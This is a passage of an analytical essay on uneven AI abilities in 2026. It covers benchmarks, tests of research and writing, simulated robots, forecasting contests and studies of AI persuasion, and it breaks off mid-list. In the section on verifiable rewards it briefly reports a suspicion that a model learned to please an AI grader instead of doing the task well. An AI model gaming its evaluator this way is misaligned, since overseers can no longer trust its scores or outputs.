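In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the Provider Adapter harness and 70.3% on the Standard one, according to an ARC Prize post quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Its Standard score was 7.6 points higher than the earlier model's, a gain about a fifth as large as the one the earlier model got from the change of harness in September. Comparing one model's Standard score with another's Provider Adapter score could easily make a difference in software look like a difference in ability.

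Success on one test in the series also doesn't guarantee success on the next. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. Both use simple visual puzzles, but the problem is fully stated in ARC-AGI-2, while the player has to discover it in ARC-AGI-3.

### Where people are still ahead

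Open-ended research is hard partly because the problem isn't fully defined in advance. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. The standard was demanding, since specialists were judging work on their own questions, and two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. Both models have had stronger successors since the study came out in July.

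An academic's experience with an early Fable model in mid-2026 is consistent with this. Future of Being Human's *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing* describes a paper that applied ten years of the academic's work to frontier AI. The paper was original and nearly good enough to submit, but it took almost two days of detailed feedback and citation checking. When the model had worked as an agent on an unfamiliar topic, the academic judged that it was much faster than a competent researcher but that its work, though good, was below the same standard.

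AI is also weak at long computer tasks, although the evidence is more about reliability than about how AI compares with people. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate ordinary software. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in simulations by OpenAI, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These results don't show how an experienced office worker would do on the same tasks in the same time.

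A test of analysing spreadsheets and reports shows how a good average can hide inconsistency. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the attempts are independent, the model's average on a single attempt must lie between 62.5% and about 91%. It would be 62.5% if the model always got the same questions right and the rest wrong, and about 91% if every question were equally hard for it, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. An accountant would much prefer the first kind of model because its failures can be identified in advance.

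### Taste and self-correction

Mollick's November 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most detailed account of what the newest models lack. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He concludes that the model almost meets this definition, and that its weak points are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

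One task was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on the reading list, and it annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them. Mollick found no major errors, and he thinks the work would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but dull. When he asked for something beautiful, the model produced a children's game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained why a poem's rhythm mattered without considering what Auden had said on the subject. The model found none of these problems on its own, but it fixed each one in minutes once Mollick pointed it out.

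The same thing happened with a research paper. The model chose a question in entrepreneurship, found data and estimated that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the design was clever and the work better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also told it to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to its methods beforehand, but it didn't.

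Mollick cautions that a dull website may show poor taste, or it may show that he failed to say what he wanted. A designer might also have got the first version wrong, but an experienced one would usually look at the result and see that nobody would enjoy it. The test has one judge and no people doing the same tasks for comparison, so it identifies a weakness without measuring its size. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds the demonstration convincing but could not try to repeat it, because he can't afford more than a few minutes of the model at a time.

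Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that Anthropic's models aren't the only ones with this problem, though these are mixed impressions rather than measurements. Mowshowitz describes Astra as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom, able to solve extremely hard problems but with trouble working out what its user wants. The company Every, whose team of 30 tries new models on its own work, called Astra a step back for writing. Other users preferred it, especially for mathematics, and one found its writing clearer than its rivals'.

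### Failures that may be out of date

Some of the most famous failures are poor guides to current models. In late 2025 or early 2026, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. The question became well known in a version about a car wash. The answers were good evidence that those chatbots could miss an obvious requirement, that the car has to be at the shop, but they are not evidence about models released since, which would have to be asked again. Even then, a single correct answer would prove little, because a developer can train a model on a famous trick question without changing how it handles new ones.

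Clock reading has improved a lot, but the best model on ClockBench still trailed the human baseline a year after the test's launch. Models also still failed at other simple visual tasks in 2026. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* reported in August that Anthropic's Fable could not count fingers. John August, a screenwriter, asked OpenAI's Codex to fit together photographed jigsaw pieces. Codex attributed its failure to the first photograph, so he laid the pieces out again on a clean, labelled background. It then traced the outlines much better but still could not fit the pieces together. These are single anecdotes, so they show that such failures are possible but can't establish how common they are.

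### Answers that can be checked

The most widely cited cause of the unevenness is that developers can train models much more effectively on verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked easily and reliably. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and the training process makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. For a programming task, the checker can run the code. This can be repeated across huge numbers of problems without anybody reading the answers.

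Nothing comparable exists for a eulogy or a business strategy. Developers can pay people to rate attempts, but this is slow and the raters disagree. They can also have another model do the rating, but the trained model may then learn to please the rater instead of doing the job well. Mowshowitz suspects this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems to him very good at producing what an AI grader will like. One would expect similar training to produce papers like the 182-page one in Mollick's test, which answers every objection and is tiresome to read, but the test cannot establish the cause.

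The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that in April 2026 Karpathy used this difference to explain why people disagree so much about AI. Some people judge it by free chatbots that make silly mistakes, he argued, while others use the best models for programming and mathematics, where verifiable rewards have produced enormous gains. Both groups are responding to something real. In 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that would extend this kind of training to every domain, but no such product had appeared when the article was published.

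Verifiability cannot fully explain the uneven pattern, because AI is weak at some tasks whose results are easy to check. A computer can draw a million clock faces and record the correct time for each. Checking whether a shirt is inside a washing machine is just as easy. Easy checking makes efficient training possible, but somebody still has to set up the training, and the model has to succeed occasionally so that there is something to reinforce.

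### Data and developers' priorities

Language models learn first from text, and there is far more text about some things than about others. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists web pages, books and transcripts of online videos among the sources in *Jagged Intelligence*. These contain an enormous amount of worked mathematics and computer code, but much less of what people find too obvious to write down, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there.

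Plentiful data can also make a model look more capable than it is. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data stopped, and much worse on later ones. Mitchell takes this as a strong sign that the older problems were in the training data, so the model could partly recall solutions instead of working them out. This is one reason a model that scores high on a published test doesn't always do as well on a company's own work.

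Developers then decide what to improve. Mollick notes that AI development has focused on code and video, which is why he also tried the new model on business, poetry and academic research. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals use for slides, spreadsheets and documents. After its release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more to do to make its models pleasant to work with and would prioritize this in future releases. A weakness that exists mainly because nobody has worked on it may disappear soon after a developer decides that customers care about it, so it is a poor basis for predicting what AI will never do.

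### Shortcuts that fail on easy cases

A model can also learn a method that works on nearly all its training data but fails elsewhere. Mitchell gives the example of a neural network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to one. The ruler was a useful clue in that collection of photographs, but it doesn't affect whether a lesion is cancerous.

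Irrelevant details can have a similar effect on language models. Researchers at Apple added some to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't matter, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. In 2025, every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why a correct answer to the standard version of a problem doesn't establish that a model has learned the general method.

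Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, makes the process visible with a model small enough to examine completely. He uses the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. The demonstration goes as follows:

1. Bhatia writes each puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and one that marks the end. The first 16 symbols describe the starting board, and each later symbol gives the tile that moves next.
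2. An ordinary algorithm solves a million randomly scrambled boards, which produces a million training sentences.
3. A small language model of the same general type as ChatGPT learns to predict the next symbol in these sentences. Before training, most of its moves are physically impossible.
4. He tests the trained model on 3,000 new boards. It plays exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996 of them, solves two more by another route and fails on two.
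5. He then gives it a board that is one move from being solved. It makes a few moves and loses by trying to move a tile that can't move. It also fails on a board that is already solved, where all it has to do is end the game.

Memorization cannot explain the success in step 4, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and a million examples cover only about one in ten million of them. The model learned something that works on boards it had never seen, but on the easy boards it assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

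The reason is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million would be unlikely to contain even one. The training set did contain a million final moves, but always at the end of a long solution, never straight after the description of a starting board. The model therefore had no examples from which to learn that a game could begin one move from the solution. People usually learn easy cases before hard ones, so they expect anyone who can do the hard ones to find the easy ones trivial.

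Bhatia's demonstration proves that a model can be nearly perfect on typical cases and fail completely on easy ones. It doesn't prove that a frontier model miscounts fingers for the same reason, because Bhatia's model was trained only on this puzzle, whereas a frontier model has been trained on examples of almost every kind of problem. Adding easy boards to the training data, as KataGo's developers did with ring positions, would probably fix this gap, but developers can do that only for gaps that somebody has found.

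Mitchell thinks the problem is more than missing examples. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is fundamental. If he is right, each repair will fix one failure, and new failures will keep appearing wherever the world differs from the training data.

### Skills that only seem easy

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People find seeing and grasping easy because the brain unconsciously does an enormous amount of work, while long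 multiplication feels hard, even though the calculation is short, because the brain has no such machinery for it.

A November 2026 test of simulated robots shows this uneven pattern. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes how Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a virtual humanoid robot with three-fingered hands in ten household and industrial tasks. All nine earned full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse, and GPT-6.2 Astra earned full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in the rack in total. Grasping was the main difficulty. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

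The test had no human participants, though most adults can load a dishwasher. Some of the gap may also come from the software around the model, as with ARC-AGI-3. In a separate experiment, Astra controlled real robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with an improved version, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, with no change to the model.

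Moravec's argument explains why human effort is a bad measure of how hard a task is to compute, but it doesn't imply that seeing and moving will always be hard for machines. Those skills took a very long time to evolve, but engineers don't have to repeat that process, so the skills need not take longer to build than ones that evolved more quickly.

### Will the gaps close?

The best argument that the remaining gaps will close is the speed at which earlier ones have closed. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 98% in fourteen months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to either 62.7% or 99.9% in under six months. Assessments of AI-written research have also become more favourable. Velikov reports in *Sign of the Future* that in April 2026, Mollick thought a paper by GPT-5.5 had sound methods but a hypothesis that was not very interesting. Seven months later, Mollick praised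 Fable 5.2's choice of question as well.

Progress can also be sudden. Velikov's *The Shape of AI* summarises Mollick's argument that one weak component can hold back a whole job. A model that handles 99% of a systematic review of medical studies still can't complete it if it can't email researchers for unpublished data. From outside, this looks like a lasting inability to do reviews, but the model can complete them as soon as a developer adds the missing capability.

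The counterargument is that the gaps that closed fastest were in mathematics problems, grid puzzles and games, where a program can check the outcome. Anyone who expects AI to improve quickly on checkable tasks and lag on the rest would predict this progress, so it can't count against that view. The improvement in Mollick's opinion of AI research is more relevant, because no program can check whether a hypothesis is interesting, but it rests on one person's reading of a few papers.

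How long each weakness in AI models lasts is more informative than how many they have at any moment. Models will always have some known weaknesses as long as critics and test designers keep looking for new ones when old ones disappear. For example, ARC Prize made ARC-AGI-3 because models were getting better at the earlier versions.

Evidence from tasks without a checker would separate the two views. Suppose researchers repeated the study by Kirgis and colleagues with each new generation of models, added human work on the same questions and did not tell the judges which was which. If acceptance of the models' results rose about as quickly as their scores in mathematics, this would suggest that ability learned on checkable tasks carries over to the others. That would favour the view that the gaps will close, particularly if developers had not trained the models on that kind of judgement. If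 scores in mathematics and programming kept rising through several generations while blind ratings of research and writing stayed flat, this would suggest that the lag is real.

The evidence so far is mixed. Astra 6.2 set a record on ARC-AGI-2 while Every's staff thought its writing had got worse, which is the pattern a lag would produce. It also took first place on TasteVal, which is meant to measure taste in designing experiments. Mowshowitz doubts that this result means much, because the test may measure experimental design rather than taste, and some of its answers may have leaked. A sound test of taste would be more informative than another record in mathematics. So would seeing a model write a 182-page paper, reread it and cut it to thirty pages unprompted.

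## Are there intellectual tasks at which nothing can do much better than a skilled human?

Even if developers close every remaining gap, AI may not outdo people at everything as clearly as it does at chess. At some tasks, a skilled person may already be close to the best possible performance. Nothing can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, because a player who makes no mistakes can always get at least a draw. If much intellectual work is like this, AI will catch up with experts and then have very little room to improve.

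The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It goes as follows:

1. AI leaves people far behind only where some human limitation matters a great deal. The main limitation is speed, which is decisive in chess but irrelevant to most real-world tasks.
2. Many other tasks have a high irreducible error, which is error that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random.
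3. Trained people already perform close to that limit, particularly in teams and with simple automated tools.
4. AI therefore cannot do much better than trained people at these tasks.

As part of this argument, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their self-interest. They admitted that it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience when trying to persuade someone.

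### What irreducible error is

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a forecaster knows this. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability she gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Lower scores are better. If she says 0.7, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the coin lands heads and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it lands tails. Her expected score is

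0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

No other forecast has a better expected score. In general, if p is the true probability and q is the forecast, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error. The second is avoidable and disappears when the forecast equals the true probability. Someone who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, so even perfect knowledge of the coin would improve his score by only 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained forecasters are in roughly this position with elections.

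However, the irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose governments win 70% of a certain kind of election, and a new poll divides these elections into two equal groups. Governments win 95% in one group and 45% in the other. A forecaster who has the poll can expect a score of (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 2, or about 0.15. Without the poll, the best score to expect is still 0.21.

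In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a post on their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they never meant irreducible error to be a fixed number, because better data lead to better forecasts. They were responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the best possible score. They replied that they meant people with modern training and tools, not the unaided brain. They think that in forecasting, unlike in chess, huge amounts of computation don't give a decisive advantage, and that a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data.

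It is hard to tell from human performance alone whether anything could do much better at a task. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the original essay, points out that people's accuracy at predicting protein structures levelled off at around 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This shows that people can be stuck well below the limit for a long time. It doesn't show that forecasting has similar room for improvement, because an election result may be random in a way that a protein's structure is not.

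### AI against the best forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 study in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters therefore leave a lot of room for improvement, so the argument that nothing can forecast much better than a skilled human can only apply to the best forecasters.

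The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. All its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data. Half of the score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms.

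In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

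Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer ones. They also hardly updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although research shows that teams do better than individuals. The institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

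The human side has an advantage too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the benchmark compares a single model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. The median cancels out many individual mistakes, so it is harder to match than a typical superforecaster. Cassi's system, however, combines several forecasts in a similar way.

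Contests in which people and AI answer the same new questions are fairer, and people have done better in them. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of its top forecasters, called Pros, outscored a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one lead was not statistically significant. Pros also did better than AI in *FutureEval Spring Results*, where ten of them answered 99 questions about events between January and May 2026. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its Pros by mid-2027.

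AI reaching parity with the best people would not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. If the best people are near the limit, improving AI systems should catch up with them and then stop gaining. If not, the systems should keep gaining after they catch up. Only results after parity can distinguish between the two views.

One result on ForecastBench does look like a ceiling. For each market question, entrants see the current market price, which is itself a forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by August 11 none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The price may already contain nearly everything anyone could know. But a forecaster who copies the price will also score about the same as the price, and Good Judgment notes that an older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with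 the prices it saw.

### Why one tournament proves little

On September 5, 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. No AI had won it before. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a ship. Jeffrey Liang, a hobbyist in Texas, spent less than 150 hours on the winning system, which beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

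Luck plays a large part in forecasting contests. If a contest has 50 questions, each about an event with a true probability of 70%, an entrant who always forecasts 60% will still get a better total Brier score than one who always forecasts 70% about 22% of the time, because he wins whenever 32 or fewer of the events happen. With 500 questions, he would win less than 1% of the time. In a field of hundreds of entrants, the winner is also likely to have been luckier than most.

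Placings can vary a lot between contests. The start-up Preseen's AI came third in the spring Cup, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), but didn't make the top five in the summer one. The entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Still, three AI systems in the top five is better evidence than a single winner, and Liang's system was also leading a separate contest between AIs at the time. Together these results are strong evidence that AI can compete with very good human forecasters, but they don't show that it has passed the best.

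Gambling profits are weak evidence for a similar reason. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the best returns among a great many gamblers will always look extraordinary.

### Forecasts that are harder to test

Most of these results concern events a few weeks or months away. The Cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly the shortest-range ones. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage over periods of years. Nobody can check this yet, because good AI forecasters have not existed for long enough.

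Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which Alexander wrote after talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes two other kinds of forecast for which there is little evidence. One is the conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if the central bank cuts interest rates. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

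A causal forecast estimates what difference the rate cut itself would make. This differs from how likely a recession is after a cut, because central banks often cut rates when they expect a recession. A recession may then be more likely after a cut even if the cut makes it milder. Forecasters can't easily be scored on causal questions, since nobody sees what would have happened without the cut. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a computer strategy game where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the outcome differs. AI might do well at this and still be poor at predicting the effects of real policies, where far more things can interfere.

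Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A forecaster could correct an error that always goes in the same direction, so it belongs to the avoidable part of the Brier score. If he is right, the best people are well short of the best possible accuracy in forecasting AI progress. Some of the experts he spoke to doubt that there is anything to explain. They argue that all AI capabilities tend to rise together, so many wrong forecasts may amount to one piece of bad luck.

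### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, which was an AI, a human persuader or, for comparison, an AI that discussed something non-political. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards they rated the proposal again.

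The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. They found talented laypeople through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

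The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group moved participants' attitudes relative to the non-political conversation, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in attitude | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
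| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The coached debaters used more facts, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. (The 4.1-point lead uses an estimate of the AI's effect from that experiment alone. Calculated the same way, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.) No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

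In its normal form, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed attitudes more.

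These results are hard to reconcile with the view that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion. The AI at full speed moved participants about 40% further than the coached debaters did, so the debaters cannot have been near the limit of how far people will change their minds in a quarter of an hour. At equal length and speed, however, the AI and the best people were about equally persuasive. There may be a limit to how persuasive 50 words can be, and skilled people may be close to it.

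When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to tell apart from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points.

### Giving away money

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, which changing one's mind about a policy doesn't require. The fourth experiment came closer to testing this. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more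 than three times the 6.6 pence increase from talking to a canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable when participants made a new decision about donating.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of test. Commenting on an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus, they pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily. They doubted that such results are much evidence of whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Their objection is reasonable, and it applies even more to £1, because a person may want to give a pound to a children's charity once somebody explains what the money buys. The experiment shows that AI's advantage extends from opinions to small, generous actions, but it doesn't test the prediction about self-interest.

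The study was also limited because the persuaders and participants were strangers who could only type to each other, and the participants had signed up for online surveys. Salespeople and negotiators might do better than debaters, and a friend or a family doctor might do better still.

### Does speed count as intellectual superiority?

Speed is part of performance whenever time is limited, so the AI was better than the debaters at persuasion in a live text conversation even if its only advantage was writing faster. Similarly, a lawyer who has read every document in a case will usually argue it better than an equally clever one who had time for only a tenth of them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute the computer's dominance in chess to speed without denying that it is dominance. But the persuasion result undermines their claim that speed rarely matters outside tasks like chess.

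It is much weaker evidence that the AI reasons better. In this study, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Someone who can produce three times as many claims has an advantage in such a contest even if they reason no better.

The argument that speed gives AI an advantage is stronger in forecasting, where forecasts are judged by their accuracy. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, argues that forecasters often rely on judgement because the proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week of such research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. If such research makes forecasts more accurate, some of the remaining error in human forecasts came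 from lack of time rather than randomness.

When a question is important enough, people can still spend a week on it. A forecast from superforecasters can take that long and cost more than $10,000, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. On a single important question, AI may therefore be cheaper without being more accurate. Its speed is more likely to make its forecasts better when there are a thousand questions, because no team of people could do as much research on them.

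### Which premises the results damage

The forecasting results only slightly weaken the ceiling argument. Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out "meaningful" superiority, not parity, and no result so far shows AI clearly ahead of the best human teams. The evidence about research speed weakens their claim that heavy computation gives no decisive advantage in forecasting, but it comes from someone who works for a forecasting company. The results don't affect their view that political events have a high irreducible error, because nobody knows how large that error is. Chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts useless beyond about 15 days, but there is no comparable estimate for politics.

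The persuasion results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case much more, at least for attitudes and small donations. They contradict the premise that trained people are already near the limit, and they show that a human limitation can be decisive in an ordinary conversation. A lead of four points is a substantial improvement when the best human persuaders achieve a change of less than ten. Narayanan and Kapoor could still call it too small to be meaningful, since they never said how large a lead would have to be.

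They could also reply that a paid 14-minute conversation differs greatly from persuading a whole population. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that it would be hard to get people to talk to an AI for that long outside a survey, and that in mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon swing elections, but it does not support the premise about the limits of human skill, because that premise concerns how well people persuade once somebody is listening.

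### Comparing AI with people who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor reply more generally that the debaters were the wrong comparison. They argue that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with its help, because people have always extended their abilities with tools. They care about the power people gain from technology, not how clever the technology is by itself. In their guide, they add that progress in AI can therefore improve both AI and the people it is compared with.

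Comparing AI alone with people who use AI makes sense for some purposes, such as when a campaign manager is deciding whether to keep her staff. As a general argument, though, the comparison makes the conclusion almost impossible to disprove, because AI alone can do better only if people make its answers worse, as essayists might when they rewrite a model's draft. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that any improvement in AI automatically counts as an improvement in people with AI.

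The former world champion Garry Kasparov promoted chess teams of a person and a computer, which he believed were stronger than the computer alone. According to the critique, the human partner had stopped adding anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. A chess player with a computer is still as good as the computer, but that isn't evidence of human ability at chess.

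To learn whether people add anything to a human-AI team, one has to compare the team with the AI alone. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. This shows that the AI helped them, but not that they improved on its forecasts. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, so their study did not test a human-AI team. A follow-up could let the debaters edit the AI's messages before sending them. If the edited messages persuaded more people than the originals, Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison would show that the debaters had contributed something. If they persuaded fewer, the AI would do better without the debaters' help.

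## Are emotions part of intelligence, and does AI lack what they contribute?

The AI that raised more money than professional canvassers in the donation experiment presumably did so partly by appealing to people's feelings. It could do that without having any feelings of its own. Whether AI lacks something that emotions give people depends on what "emotion" means, and the word can refer to at least four things:

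- Recognising feelings means telling from a face, a voice or a text what somebody feels. A nurse does this when she notices that a patient who claims to be fine is frightened.
- Reasoning about feelings means knowing what causes them and what would change them. The nurse works out that the word "biopsy" frightened him and that an explanation would help.
- Emotional steering means having internal states that direct attention and choice. The nurse's worry sends her back to check on him, although nothing on his chart requires it.
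- Feeling is the experience itself, or what it is like for the nurse to be worried.

A performance test can measure recognition and reasoning, because researchers can compare the answers with what the patient reports or what experts agree on. Steering affects a test score only by making choices better or worse, so to study it, researchers have to find the internal states involved and see how choices change when those states change or disappear. No test score can show whether a system feels anything, because a score records only what the system does.

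### The case that reasoning needs emotion

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation for a brain tumour. Elliot still scored well above average on intelligence tests, and his memory and language were normal. But he lost his job, went bankrupt in a business venture and divorced twice. When he had papers to sort, he could spend an afternoon deciding whether to arrange them by date, size or subject. He described his misfortunes without any sign of distress. In the laboratory, he could think of many sensible ways to handle a social problem, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

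Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). As *Unconscious knowledge* describes it, the brain associates situations with the bodily changes that accompanied them, and it recalls those associations in similar situations. It works as follows:

1. Somebody makes a choice that turns out badly, and her body reacts, for instance with a racing heart.
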